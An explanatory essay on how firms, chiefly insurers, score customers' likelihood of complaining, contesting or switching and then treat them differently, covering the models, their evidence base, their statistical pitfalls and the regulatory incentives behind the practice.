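# How firms predict which customers will complain, contest or switch, and treat them differently

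## What the practice is and how strong the evidence for it can be

A firm can use its customer data to estimate who will respond to a decision that goes against them by complaining about a charge, appealing a refusal, suing, or taking their business elsewhere. It can then give those customers better prices, settlements or service than others get. Much of the public record on the practice comes from insurance, but the method could work for any firm that makes many decisions about individuals and hears back from only a few of them.

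Suppose a hailstorm damages two identical roofs on one street. Both owners hold the same policy with the same insurer, and each repair will cost $14,000. The insurer's model estimates a 60 percent chance that the first owner will dispute a low offer, perhaps because she disputed a claim three years ago, and a 5 percent chance that the second owner will. The insurer offers $14,000 to the first and $11,000 to the second, and both accept, so the insurer keeps $3,000 that it owed the second owner. Neither owner learns of the other's offer, and no complaint reaches the state insurance department.

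Customers *contest* a decision when they complain about it, dispute it, appeal it or sue over it, and they *switch* when they cancel or leave for a competitor. The 60 and 5 percent in the hail case are *contest scores*, a model's estimates of the probability that a given customer will contest a given decision.

### Leaving and complaining

An unhappy customer can put pressure on a firm by ceasing to buy or by staying and complaining. The economist Albert Hirschman gave these responses their usual names, exit and voice, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). He was most interested in how the two interact. Nigeria's railways had stayed bad even though trucks competed with them for freight. Hirschman thought this was because the shippers who would have complained most about poor service were the first to switch to trucks. The railways lost their most demanding critics, along with some revenue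 that the state could replace.

Household customers often complain and threaten to leave in the same phone call. In Insurance Journal's *Price Optimization and Insurance* (2026), a columnist writes that the family's cable company raises its monthly fee every year. The columnist's wife calls to complain, and the company backs down to keep the couple from cancelling. The columnist suspects that many other customers pay the higher fee without ever calling.

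The complaint works there because it carries a threat to leave. But a customer with no competitor worth switching to can still contest a decision through a complaints procedure, a regulator or a court. For example, an American patient whose health insurer refuses to cover a scan in March can appeal at once, but can seldom change insurers before the next enrolment season.

Most people do neither over small sums. In *Theory of the Nudnik*, the law professors Arbel and Shapira (2019) study the exceptions, the customers who call, demand a manager, post reviews and file lawsuits. ("Nudnik" is Yiddish for, roughly, a nag.) *The Distributive Impacts of Nudnik-based Activism* (Furth-Matzkin 2021), a response to their article, repeats their example of a four-dollar overcharge. For most people, it makes no sense to spend hours fighting over four dollars, but a nudnik gets satisfaction from the pursuit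 itself. Complaining is also a collective-action problem, because the person who complains bears the whole burden, while everybody gains if the firm changes its behavior. And people can't object to a loss they haven't noticed. The owner with the $11,000 offer would first have to find out what the repair should cost.

Furth-Matzkin also cites a survey that asked 1,215 American consumers to recall their most recent bad experience as consumers. The most common response was to complain to the store or company. People probably remember the experiences that upset them, so many may still stay silent about small or hidden losses. But the survey suggests that a firm can't count on every customer to keep quiet, so it would want to know which ones will.

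### What sets the practice apart

Customers who object have traditionally protected those who don't. For decades, as Furth-Matzkin recounts, scholars of consumer contracts relied on an "informed minority" theory. Even if most customers never read the fine print, some do, and a seller who cannot tell which ones has a reason to offer everyone fair terms. A well-known weakness of the theory is that in many markets almost nobody reads the terms. In Arbel and Shapira's version, one vocal customer can be enough when a review or a news story reaches thousands of others.

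Both versions depend on the firm not treating likely troublemakers separately. A usable contest score lets the firm do so, which removes the protection. Arbel and Shapira warn that sellers can identify potential nudniks and "disarm" them before they draw attention to misconduct, or can avoid selling to them. Avoiding the sale is hardly better treatment for the nudnik, but it keeps the misconduct just as quiet.

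The practice is distinctive because it gives the better deal to the people who would otherwise have exposed the worse one. The first homeowner might have hired her own assessor, written to the regulator and discovered that the insurer was underpaying for roofs all over town. Once she has the $14,000, she has no reason to. The cable company, by contrast, makes its concession only after a customer calls to complain, and the complaint leaves a record. If the company had predicted the call and skipped the increase for that one household, there would have been no complaint to record.

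Several more familiar practices also produce unequal treatment, and it is easy to confuse them with this one.

Insurers ordinarily price by risk or cost. *Artificial Intelligence Governance Principles* (2021), a report from an expert group convened by the European insurance supervisor EIOPA, describes the private insurance premium as payment for individual risk, with higher prices for higher risks. The 2026 Insurance Journal column makes the fair point that two customers with identical risk may cost an insurer different amounts to administer, and that charging for the difference is proper. But a customer who often complains presumably costs more to serve, so pricing by cost would raise that customer's premium, while contest prediction lowers it. An insurer could answer that lawsuits are a cost too, and that paying likely litigants promptly avoids them. That may well be true, but avoiding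 a lawsuit does not change what a roof costs to repair.

Pricing by willingness to pay is harder to separate from this practice. Airlines and hotels have long charged people different prices for much the same thing. In insurance, this is usually called *price optimization*, which means using a *demand model* to adjust prices away from cost. The model estimates how likely a customer is to buy or stay at each price. Consumer Reports' *CR letter calling on state insurance commissioners to condemn “price optimization”* concerns one such case, an Allstate car insurance plan in Maryland that sought to vary customers' price rises by their willingness to pay. Willingness to pay and passivity don't always go together. Someone who could easily afford an extra $20 a month may cancel over it on principle.

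Price optimization comes closest to the practice when the demand model identifies customers who will not shop around, because the firm then raises their prices and spares the customers whose departure would have made the increase unprofitable. It still falls short of buying off complainers, because a customer who leaves without complaining gives a regulator no information.

A similar problem arises with insurance claims. *Claims optimization* means setting a claim payment by what the claimant is likely to accept instead of what the insurer owes. EIOPA's expert group says insurers should be very critical of using either "willingness to accept" or willingness to pay as a target. A claimant may take a low offer because she needs the cash this week or because she hates arguments. Only the second reason concerns contesting, and a model trained on past acceptances might not distinguish the two.

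The amount an insurer owes can be uncertain. In his conference slides *Bias Ethics in Models and Algorithms*, Helfand (2019) notes that an insurer's duty of good faith requires an offer within a reasonable range, and asks whether that duty lets the insurer use personal data to persuade a claimant to accept the bottom of the range. If the reasonable range for the hail damage ran from $11,000 to $14,000, both homeowners would have received reasonable offers, but the insurer would still have used the contest score to decide which of them got the extra $3,000.

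Some mistreatment falls on everyone, such as long hold times, pointless forms and payments that are uniformly too low. Consumer Federation of America's *Insurers Can Manipulate Computer Systems to Broadly Underpay Injury Claims* (2012) alleges that most of the largest American insurers used claims software they could easily adjust to underpay injured people across the board. Such a policy also affects people who are willing to fight, and some of them do. Their lawsuits can produce evidence, such as the newly released court documents the federation partly relied on. Friction does sort customers, since only the persistent get to the end of the queue, but they identify themselves by complaining, so the firm doesn't need to predict who they are.

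### From data to treatment

A firm collects *data* about a customer, uses it to make a *prediction*, and applies a *decision rule* that turns the prediction into a price or an offer. The result is *different treatment* for that customer. Outsiders can usually see very little of this process.

A warning from Missouri's insurance department, which Insurance Journal reported, can be laid out along these lines. The data are that a policyholder neither complained nor cancelled after the last increase. The prediction is that this person will put up with another. The decision rule allows a further increase, or holds back a reduction for which the customer would otherwise qualify. The treatment is a premium higher than the customer's risk warrants. What the customer sees is a renewal notice with a single number on it and nothing to compare it with. (The association of US state insurance regulators,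 the NAIC, counts a consumer's likelihood of complaining among the pricing factors that may break the law.)

Showing that a firm engages in the practice requires evidence of the prediction, the treatment and the rule that connects them. Most of the available evidence covers only one or two of these. A firm may have a score that predicts which customers will contest a decision but never use it to set offers; it might use the score only to send awkward claims to its most experienced staff. Two customers may also pay different prices for reasons that have nothing to do with any score.

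### Five grades of evidence

Claims about the practice vary a lot in how well anyone has established them. Five labels keep them apart:

- *Documented in use*: a regulator, a court or the firm's own records show that the firm applied the method to real customers. Maryland's insurance regulator said that at least some insurers' rate filings had incorporated price optimization, according to Insurance Journal's *Maryland Insurers Using ‘Price Optimization’ Ordered to File Corrective Action Plan* (2014).
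- *Documented as explored*: records show that a firm studied or planned the method, but not that it went ahead. A US Senate inquiry found that UnitedHealthcare, a large health insurer, had looked into predicting which denials patients would appeal.
- *Alleged*: someone accuses a firm in a lawsuit, a complaint or an open letter, and no court or regulator has settled the matter. Consumer Federation of America (2014), writing with a second consumer group, told regulators that software from the vendor Earnix rested on raising prices for people less likely to shop around.
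- *Advertised by vendors*: a company offers the tool for sale, whoever may be using it. Helfand lists "litigation propensity scores" from the software company SAS.
- *Inferred from outcomes*: customers fare differently in a way that the practice would explain. One investigation of AI pricing tools in retail found that prices for an identical product differed by as much as 23 percent from customer to customer, as the 2026 Insurance Journal column relates.

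Only the first grade of evidence shows the practice happening, and even then it matters what exactly the record documents. The Maryland regulator's statement concerned price optimization in general, mostly in car and home insurance, and the agency added that it did not yet know the full extent. Its bulletin to insurers is more relevant, because it described one pricing model that used past complaints to predict which policyholders would not accept an increase. A policyholder who had complained before could be charged a lower premium than another customer with identical risk. But the bulletin's description of the model doesn't show how many insurers used it or how many customers paid more as a result.

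Vendors' claims have a different weakness. Helfand also quotes the data company LexisNexis as saying that using analytics to evaluate claims can reduce attorney involvement by 25 to 49 percent and severity payments (roughly, the average cost per claim) by 15 to 25 percent. These figures are good evidence of what a seller thinks insurers want, but not of where the savings come from. Fewer claimants might hire lawyers because the insurer made fair offers sooner, or because it found the people who would settle cheaply, and the figures would be the same in either case.

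Outcomes are similarly ambiguous. EIOPA's expert group cites a British regulator's finding that people on lower incomes paid more for home insurance than people on higher incomes. This could be because their homes were riskier, because they shopped around less, even with no model involved, or because insurers used a model to predict who would shop around.

One reason documented use is rare is secrecy. Firms treat their models as confidential, and outsiders often have to take a vendor's word for what a product does. The two consumer groups that wrote about Earnix complained of this. They said the company had earlier described its software as a tool for maximizing profit, based on how customers respond to price, but then told regulators that it merely aided managers' judgment. Maryland's regulator could examine rates because insurers file them with the state. Insurers do not file individual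 settlement offers, so a contest score used to set a payout is harder to find than one used to set a premium.

The other reason is that regulators, journalists and courts learn of misconduct largely from the people it hurts, and here the firm has chosen those people because they are unlikely to speak up. The likely complainers have been paid in full and have nothing to report. The NAIC's consumer representatives requested its hearing on insurers' use of consumer data in settling property and casualty claims, according to Carlton Fields' *Catching Up to Insurers’ Use of Big Data*. Claimants would have had little to bring to such a hearing, since a person with one settlement offer cannot tell that a neighbour got a better one.

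## How firms estimate who will contest or leave

Phone companies have long tried to predict which customers will *churn*, the industry's term for switching. Researchers have published many churn models because some operators' records are public. Models of who will contest a decision are published less often, but a firm can build one the same way. It collects past cases in which it knows what the customer did, fits a model that predicts the behaviour from what it knew beforehand, and applies the model to current customers.

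### The label and the inputs

The firm first chooses a *label*, a yes or no that records whether the customer in each past case did what the firm wants to predict. For contesting, the label could record a complaint, an appeal, a lawsuit, the hiring of a lawyer or a chargeback (a card payment that the customer gets the bank to reverse). For switching, it usually records a cancellation.

The labels used to train these predictions are often rough. In *Towards Real-time Customer Experience Prediction for Telecommunication Operators*, Diaz-Aviles, Pinelli and colleagues (2015) treated a call to customer care as the sign of a bad experience on a phone network, although people also call with simple questions. Sometimes the firm has no usable record. Milliman's *How does attorney involvement impact workers’ compensation claims?* (2022) says that claims systems seldom record accurately whether a claimant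 has a lawyer. Milliman's software searched the notes of adjusters, the staff who handle claims, and found lawyers in 36 percent of the claims in which an injured worker had lost work time. Milliman is a consultancy that sells claims prediction, so its account is mainly evidence of what is on offer.

The timing of the data also matters, because later records may reveal the outcome being predicted. In *Who's Likely to sue?*, a student project on small-business insurance claims, Wu, Calmasini and Xu (2018) used data from the 21-day mark to predict which claimants would get a lawyer within two years. In a companion project, *Predicting Insurance Claim Litigation*, Lu, Chen and Barel also used the text of adjusters' notes, and "attorney" was among the most important words. Some of those notes may have mentioned a lawyer the claimant already had, which is what the model was supposed to predict.

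The *inputs* are whatever the firm knew about the customer before the outcome. A Brazilian marketing study, *Propensity Customer the Proposition of Lawsuits* (2014), estimated an electricity customer's probability of suing from the customer's profile, reasons for complaining and history of administrative actions. The power company in the Brazilian state of Maranhão bills customers for "unregistered consumption" when it detects electricity theft, and some of them sue. In a later study, *Predição de ações judiciais de consumo não registrado*, Gomes, Almeida and colleagues assembled 1,169 inputs on each of 2,488,758 customers, of whom 14,274 (0.57 percent) had sued. The inputs covered location, electricity use, disconnections, energy losses at the local transformer, earlier bills for unregistered use and earlier lawsuits.

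Other models rely on what the firm did to the customer. *Smart Prediction of the Complaint Hotspot Problem in Mobile Network* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) predicts complaints to China Mobile from 30 fields of network data on the service customers received. The company uses the model daily to locate faults and the users they affect. Oliveira (2019) predicted which telecom customers would contact their provider about a bill, aiming to reduce billing problems.

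Firms can also base their estimates on a customer's device and address, and on data from outside suppliers. Debt collectors, for example, can buy lists of people who have sued collectors before.

### From inputs to a probability

The simplest common model is *logistic regression*. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results to a constant, and converts the total *z* into a probability *p*:

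z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The x's are the inputs, the b's are the weights, b₀ is the constant, and e is about 2.718. Software picks the weights that make the outcomes in the past cases most probable.

Suppose that the insurer in the hail case has fitted such a model to its earlier low offers. The constant is −2.9. A dispute in the past five years adds 1.8, a request for a written breakdown of the estimate adds 0.9, and each phone call since the storm adds 0.3. These weights are invented. The first owner disputed a claim three years ago, has asked for a breakdown and has called twice. Her total is −2.9 + 1.8 + 0.9 + 0.6 = 0.4, which gives a probability of 60 percent. The second owner has done none of these things, so the total stays at −2.9 and the probability is 5 percent. Without the earlier dispute, the first owner's total would be −1.4 and her probability 20 percent,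 a third of what it is now.

Logistic regression in this form adds up the effect of each input separately. Two phone calls might mean little after a quick payment and a lot after a slow one, but the model can't represent this unless someone adds that combination by hand. *Boosted trees* can learn such combinations from the data. A decision tree sorts customers through a series of yes-or-no questions, and boosting adds many small trees in turn, each fitted to the errors the earlier ones left. Gomes and colleagues and the China Mobile team both used boosted trees.

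### Reading what customers write and say

Much of what a firm knows about a customer's temper is in text. According to a sales leaflet on Guidewire's insurance software marketplace, commercial car insurers gather a lot of information by phone, and adjusters enter much of it as cryptic notes. Language models handle such notes well.

In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built with funding from the Casualty Actuarial Society. A language model first reads each document in a claim file separately, including phone transcripts and adjusters' notes. A second step merges the results, giving some documents more weight than others, and fills in up to 36 variables for each claim, including litigation risk, the likelihood of settlement, and the claimant's cooperation on a scale from "excellent" to "adversarial". An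 insurer could use these variables directly to score how likely a claimant is to contest, although the project's stated purposes are setting reserves, pricing and managing claims. Two clinical experts rated how well the output matched the documents, and gave it 4 out of 5 or better in every category they reviewed, which included litigation risk but not cooperation. Because the claim files were synthetic, the study could not test the litigation risk estimates against actual lawsuits.

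Three related systems analyze complaints and support tickets that customers have already submitted, so none of them estimates who will complain. Nguyen (2024), in *From Machine Learning to Theoretical Concepts and Wellbeing*, used a text model to separate airline complaints that sought a solution from "vigilant" ones that aimed to punish the airline. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (2026) uses the text of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator to predict which ones will end with the firm paying money. *TickIt* (2025) describes a language model in use at the cloud provider Volcano Engine that decides which support tickets to escalate. An AI agent could draw similar inferences while the customer is still talking.

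### Checking the score

A contest score can rank customers correctly and still give the wrong probabilities. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, calls correct ranking "discrimination" and correct probabilities "calibration".

The usual measure of ranking is the *AUC*, the chance that a randomly chosen customer who contested has a higher score than a randomly chosen customer who didn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration means that, for example, about 20 percent of customers with a score of 20 percent contest.

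The student project on insurance claims shows that a model can rank customers usefully even when its probabilities are far too high. Wu and colleagues sorted claimants into tenths by predicted probability of litigating. In the top tenth, 53 of 165 claimants litigated, against 2 of 166 in the bottom tenth, but the model had predicted about 135 in the top tenth. A likely reason is that the students had tried training on artificially balanced data, in which litigants were much more common than in reality. An insurer could still use the ranking to decide which files to read first. But if it multiplied the probability by the cost of a lawsuit to decide how much to offer, it would badly overestimate the expected cost.

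In *Tabular Foundation Models vs Tuned Gradient Boosting for Telecom Churn* (Polas, 2026), one model underestimated churn at the French operator Orange by 2.1 percentage points, when the true rate was 7.3 percent. Under assumed costs, a campaign that relied on the model's probabilities lost 15.7 percent of the attainable profit. Adjusting the probabilities using a separate group of customers cut the loss to between 6 and 8 percent.

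Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is a poor measure of a model when few people contest. In the Brazilian test data, a model that predicted no lawsuits would have been right 99.4 percent of the time. Gomes and colleagues' ordinary boosted trees were 99.5 percent accurate but missed 4,538 of the 5,714 customers who sued. When they trained on batches with equal numbers of customers who had and had not sued, the model identified 5,547 of the 5,714 but also flagged 90,710 people who had not sued.

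Published accuracies can also mislead when data from test customers is used in training. Many churn studies use IBM's table of 7,043 fictional customers, and some report accuracies of 95 to 99 percent. Roy audited a common shortcut in which researchers create extra examples of leavers by blending existing ones before they set aside the test customers. About 36 percent of the extra examples derived from test customers, and the models' scores on a standard measure rose by 13 points. Roy did not rerun the best-known 99 percent result, so its cause remains unknown. On the same table, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Customer Churn Prediction in Telecommunications* (2026) found an AUC of about 0.84 for logistic regression, and more elaborate models did no better.

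Results on real customers are mostly more modest:

| Study | Behaviour predicted | People in the data | Share who did it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polas, US carrier | Leaving | 51,047 | 28.8% | AUC 0.62 (logistic), 0.69 (boosted trees), 0.70 (best model) |
| Polas, Orange | Leaving | 50,000 | 7.3% | AUC 0.70 (logistic), 0.73 (boosted trees), 0.75 (best model) |
| Lu and colleagues | Litigating an insurance claim | 8,447 | 14.4% | AUC 0.70 (logistic) |
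| Gomes and colleagues | Suing over a power bill | 2,488,758 | 0.57% | Caught 97% of suers by flagging about 10% of customers |

TabPFN-3.5 is the best model in both of Polas's rows. It is a recent kind of network, pretrained on synthetic tables, that uses the firm's past customers as examples without further training. Its AUC was less than 0.02 higher than that of tuned boosted trees. On 2,836 customers of an Iranian operator, its AUC reached 0.997, so the data seem to matter far more than the choice of model.

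The Brazilian result looks like the strongest, although only about 6 percent of the flagged customers had sued. That is ten times the average rate, and a firm might be willing to take extra care with a tenth of its customers. The 97 percent figure may also overstate how well the model predicts. Gomes and colleagues describe dividing their data by customer, not by date, and the inputs included earlier lawsuits, so the model may partly have identified people whose lawsuits were already on file.

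The power company's parent, Equatorial Energia, paid for a fuller system with Brazil's electricity regulator. NCA-UFMA's *SiPAJu*, a project page from the university group that built the system, describes a score that places consumers in four risk tiers. The tiers guide action plans such as outreach, maintenance and bill reviews. The page lists the system's benefits as expected outcomes, so it documents a system the company explored, not how the company treated customers. If the company did use it as described, customers who seemed likely to sue would have been more likely to get a wrong bill reviewed.

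Like SAS, Ventiv markets a litigation score to insurers, which it advertises on its sales page *Optimizing Claims*. The claims administrator Sedgwick (2025) also has a sales page promoting models that flag likely litigation early.

### People who never had a reason to complain

A firm can label customers as people who complain, contest or leave only after it has treated them badly enough to provoke them. Someone who would fight any unfair bill but has never received one looks the same to the firm as someone who would pay it quietly.

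In the Brazilian case, a customer can only sue over a bill for unregistered use if the company sends one. The probability of a lawsuit is therefore a product:

P(sues) = P(gets the bill) × P(sues, given the bill)

If 10 percent of customers in one district get such a bill and 5 percent of those sue, the lawsuit rate is 0.5 percent. The rate is the same in a district where 1 percent get one and half of those sue. A model trained on all customers would score the two districts alike, although billed customers in the second are ten times as likely to sue. One input to Gomes and colleagues' model was whether the customer had already had such a bill, so the model may have been largely identifying people the company had billed.

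Workers' compensation, which pays employees injured at work, has the same problem. Insurance Journal (2012) reported that, in a review of almost 7,000 claims, the main factors in workers' decisions to hire lawyers were workplace trust, fear of a denial and the severity of the injury. Savych and Neumark's *Unresolved Conflict in Workers' Compensation* studied more than 950,000 claims and used delays in the first payment as a source of variation in who hires a lawyer, which works only if slow payment makes workers more likely to hire one. If it does, the label "hired a lawyer" partly reflects how the insurer behaved.

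A firm can improve its estimates by training its model only on customers who received a comparable bad decision. It still can't distinguish customers who knew the decision was bad and accepted it from those who didn't know. A homeowner who accepts $11,000 for a roof without knowing what a roof costs is recorded as someone who doesn't contest.

### Scores that change their own evidence

When a firm acts on its scores, it changes the behaviour that it will later use to retrain the model. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 policyholders a 60 percent chance of disputing an offer. The insurer pays them all in full, and only 20 dispute anything. If the insurer retrains the model on that year's cases without including the size of the offer as an input, the new model will give similar policyholders about a 2 percent chance. The insurer will then start sending them low offers, and more of them will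 dispute.

A firm can test its model fairly before acting on the predictions, because no campaign has yet changed who leaves. *Customer churn prediction in telecom using machine learning and social network analysis* (2019) reports an AUC of 89 percent for the operator SyriaTel on a new period "without any proactive action from marketing". To test the model fairly once it acts on the predictions, the firm needs a random group of customers whose treatment doesn't depend on the score. Sapru (2025), in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting*, similarly advises firms to keep some randomness in who gets which offer, so that they can continue learning from the results.

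Firms may not notice the fault for some time. Milliman's *The ultimate guide to predictive analytics in P&C insurance claims* (2021), which promotes the company's own product, warns that a model fitted too closely to old claims typically loses accuracy as new data arrive. A manager who sees accuracy fall could easily blame overfitting when the cause is the firm's own use of the score.

### Innocent inputs that stand in for something else

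The model in the hail example doesn't use age, language, income or race as inputs. But a homeowner who speaks little English is less likely to phone twice and ask for a written breakdown, and someone who can't take calls at work may not phone either. The model would give both of them low scores, and the insurer would underpay them more often without asking what language they speak or what they earn. A *proxy* is an input that carries information about another trait in this way.

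The published litigation models include likely proxies for vulnerability. Wu and colleagues found that the delay between an accident and the report of it was the strongest predictor, with the state and the claimant's age also important. Lu and colleagues gave the reporting delay nearly half of the total weight and age another 14 percent. Both models use age directly, but the delay could reflect many things, including the kind of injury, trouble with the form, or fear of the employer. Longer delays were associated with more litigation, so a proxy can raise a vulnerable group's score as well as lower it.

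Using addresses is a more obvious worry. Savych and Neumark also used the local rate of lawyer involvement to help explain who hires a lawyer. A model that includes the address would tend to give lower scores where few people use lawyers, and neighbourhoods often also differ in income and race. Deleting race from the data does not help if the address remains. An insurer might lose little accuracy by dropping the address, at least in some lines of business. Milliman's guide says that outside data such as demographics improve predictions only minimally in workers' compensation, where treatment details are more useful than the claimant's address.

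### Predicting what an offer will change

A contest score doesn't tell the firm whether a better offer would make a difference. For that the firm needs the *uplift*, the change in behaviour that the offer causes. Let Y = 1 if the customer contests, T = 1 if the insurer makes the full offer and T = 0 if it makes the low one, and let x stand for the customer's inputs. Then:

uplift(x) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, x) − P(Y = 1 | T = 0, x)

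The second term is the contest score for a low offer. For the first homeowner it is 60 percent. If a full offer would lower her chance of contesting to 2 percent, the uplift is −58 percentage points. A third homeowner also scores 60 percent but would have a 55 percent chance of contesting even a full offer, so the uplift is only −5 points. A firm that went by the contest score would pay both of them the extra $3,000, though the money would barely change the third homeowner's chance of contesting.

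Firms can't observe uplift for a single customer. *Robust Uplift Modeling with Large-Scale Contexts for Real-time Marketing* (2025) explains that a customer either gets the offer or doesn't, so one of the two responses is always missing. Firms therefore estimate the difference between the two responses from groups of similar customers, ideally after assigning the offer at random. Without random assignment, the customers who got the offer may already have differed from the rest.

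Some customers react badly to being approached. *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026) calls them "sleeping dogs". Sapru describes a subscription service that had been sending retention messages to the customers with the worst retention scores. A randomized test showed that those with very low scores responded negatively, perhaps because they found the messages intrusive. The old rule selected 34.69 percent of customers, while the uplift model selected 6.47 percent. In one estimate, retention was 95.8 percent with the uplift model and 92.4 percent with the old rule. In another, it was 93.4 and 93.0 percent. The gain in retention could be substantial or close to nothing, but the service could apparently send far fewer messages without losing customers.

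Roy's audit concluded that a phone company should make a $50 offer to anyone with more than about a 4 to 7 percent chance of leaving. The calculation assumes that everyone who would otherwise leave stays if they receive the offer. An uplift model would test that assumption.

Uplift models are in commercial use. *LCM-Promo* (2026) reports a trial on lapsed customers of the food delivery company iFood. The uplift model raised conversions by 1 percent and cut promotion costs by 6 percent compared with the earlier method. iFood then extended the model to all its lapsed customers.

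A company can easily test discounts by giving them out at random, without having to explain its choices to anyone. To measure properly how much a full offer reduces disputes, though, an insurer would have to offer randomly chosen claimants less than it owed them, and doing so would create a written record. An insurer that avoids this experiment has to rely on past offers, where adjusters may already have paid more to the people who seemed likely to object.

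## Why it pays to treat likely complainers better

A contest score earns a firm money only if the firm uses it to treat some customers differently. Whether doing so is profitable depends on how the cost of paying a customer in full compares with the expected cost of trying to pay less.

### The decision rule

Say a firm owes a customer V dollars and is considering a lower offer, s. With probability q the customer contests the offer, and the firm then pays the full V plus c, the cost of the contest itself (staff time, lawyers, any penalty). Otherwise the customer takes s. On average the low offer costs

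(1 − q)s + q(V + c)

while paying in full costs V. The low offer is therefore cheaper when

q < (V − s) / (V − s + c)

If V is $1,000, s is $700 and c is $200, the threshold is 300/500, or 0.6. A firm that cared only about this calculation would pay $1,000 to anyone with a contest score above 60 percent and offer $700 to everyone else. In the hail case, $3,000 was at stake and the first owner scored 60 percent, so paying her in full makes sense if a dispute would cost the insurer more than $2,000.

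The threshold depends on c, the extra cost to the firm of a contest. If c is zero, the threshold is 1 and the firm may as well try the low offer on everybody, because at worst it pays what it already owed.

The rule assumes that everyone who contests wins, but many lose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Commitment and Nitpicky Behaviors in Insurance*, cite records of 136,232 complaints about American property and casualty insurers between 2005 and 2011. Most concerned claim settlements, and nearly 60 percent of those ended in the consumer's favour. If customers who contest win 60 percent of the time and still keep their $700 when they lose, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.79.

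The rule also assumes that nobody contests a full payment. If a customer contests one with probability r, paying in full costs V + rc, and the threshold becomes (V − s + rc) / (V − s + c). For the third homeowner in the hail example, q is 0.6 and r is 0.55. With the dollar amounts used here, her threshold is 0.82, which is above her q, so she gets the low offer.

Economists have long analysed lawsuits in a similar way. *AI and the law* (2024) sets out the standard model of settlement, which it traces to work by Landes, Gould and Shavell between 1971 and 1982. A plaintiff will accept any offer above the expected award minus the cost of going to court. A plaintiff with a 90 percent chance of winning $1,000 and costs of $150 would therefore settle for as little as $750. Another with the same chance of winning, who would have to take unpaid leave and pay a lawyer at a total cost of $600, would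 settle for as little as $300. The defendant would lose $900 on average at trial and spend $200 on the case, and so would pay either plaintiff up to $1,100 to avoid it.

An offer of $700 is below the first plaintiff's minimum and well above the second's. The firm can't see these minimums, so q is its estimate of the chance that the offer is too low for a given person. Lowering the offer, s, therefore raises q, and the firm can choose the size of the offer as well as who gets it. If a customer has a 5 percent chance of contesting $700, that offer costs the firm $725 on average. If cutting it to $500 raised the chance only to 15 percent, the average cost would drop to $605.

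### A thousand claims

Now suppose the firm owes $1,000 to each of 1,000 claimants. Nine hundred of them have a 5 percent chance of contesting an offer of $700, and the other hundred have an 80 percent chance. The numbers are invented, and we assume the score identifies the two groups perfectly.

| Policy | Average cost per claim | Contests | People who end up underpaid | Total they lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
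| Pay everyone in full | $1,000.00 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Offer everyone $700 | $762.50 | 125 | 875 | $262,500 |
| Offer $700 only to the unlikely complainers | $752.50 | 45 | 855 | $256,500 |

Nearly all the money comes from underpaying people, which the firm could do without a model. Using the score to identify likely complainers and pay them more adds $10 a claim. The firm pays an extra $6,000 to the 20 likely complainers who would have accepted the low offer, but avoids $16,000 in costs from the 80 who would have contested it.

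Treating likely complainers better reduces complaints far more than it reduces customers' losses, so anyone judging the firm by its complaints would wrongly conclude that it had reformed. Contests fall by 64 percent, from 125 to 45, but nine in ten claimants still get the low offer and customers' combined loss shrinks by only about 2 percent.

With a less accurate score, even the $10 can disappear. Each likely complainer the firm correctly pays in full saves it $100 on average, but each quiet customer it pays in full by mistake costs it $275. The firm breaks even only if about 73 percent of the people it flags are likely complainers. If it still flags a hundred people but only half are likely complainers, the average cost is $771.25, which is more than if it underpaid everyone.

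Real scores may well fall short of the 60 percent needed to break even at these costs. In the student project on insurance claims, only about a third of the top-scoring tenth litigated. But a lawsuit usually costs far more than $200. With the same $300 at stake, paying that whole tenth in full would save money if each lawsuit cost the insurer more than about $630. Direct savings therefore justify targeting more easily when the score predicts lawsuits than when it predicts angry phone calls. For phone calls, a firm would need a reason beyond direct savings to want fewer complaints.

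### Regulators who count complaints

Regulators often give firms a reason to treat likely complainers better. NCOIL's *Market Conduct Surveillance Model Law* (2025), a template from an association of state legislators who work on insurance, allows a targeted examination of an insurer when, among other grounds, the number or ratio of confirmed complaints is high enough to suggest a pattern of unfair practices. Rhode Island has enacted a similar provision that does not require the complaints to be confirmed (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Market analysis procedures*).

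Missouri's insurance department, Missouri DCI, publishes a complaint index for each company and line of business:

index = 100 × (company complaints / company premium) ÷ (industry complaints / industry premium)

An index of 100 is average, and lower is better. If an insurer with an index of 235 began targeting as in the example, and the share of contests that reached the department stayed the same, its index would drop to about 85. The drop might well be larger, because the customers it now pays in full are probably the ones most willing to write to a regulator.

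The possibility of a regulatory examination also makes targeting more valuable to the insurer. Suppose a regulator examines any insurer with more than 100 contests per 1,000 claims, and an examination costs the insurer $50,000. Underpaying everyone would then cost $812,500 in total, compared with $752,500 for targeting. The score would save the insurer $60,000 instead of $10,000, although customers would be no better off than before.

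Under the NCOIL model, complaint counts, an insurer's annual filings or a pattern of violations can lead to an examination. But the model defines a complaint as a communication to the insurance department, so a dispute that the insurer settles over the phone doesn't count toward the complaint ratio. The insurer also gets a chance to resolve any issues the department's analysis finds before the department takes further action.

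Medicare, the American public health programme for older and disabled people, rates the private plans that cover many of its members, and the ratings determine bonus payments. Complaints about a plan and members choosing to leave it each carry a weight of 2 in the *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. That is twice the weight of breast cancer screening. This incentive will soon end, because CMS's *Contract Year 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Final Rule* (2026) removes eleven measures. A table from the law firm Reed Smith shows that these include complaints, departures and two measures of how plans handle appeals, all dropped starting with the 2029 ratings. CMS said it was removing measures of administrative processes and measures on which plans did too uniformly well for patients to tell them apart. However, a uniformly low number of complaints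 is weak evidence of good treatment if plans can predict who will complain and treat those members better.

### Hassle as a way of sorting customers

Firms could separate persistent customers from the rest long before they began scoring customers. The main theory of how this works comes from *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019), by the marketing scholars Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu. They model a complaints department with two levels of staff. First-level agents can pay out only limited amounts, and a customer who wants more has to escalate to a manager. Dukes and Zhu call the time and patience this takes the hassle cost.

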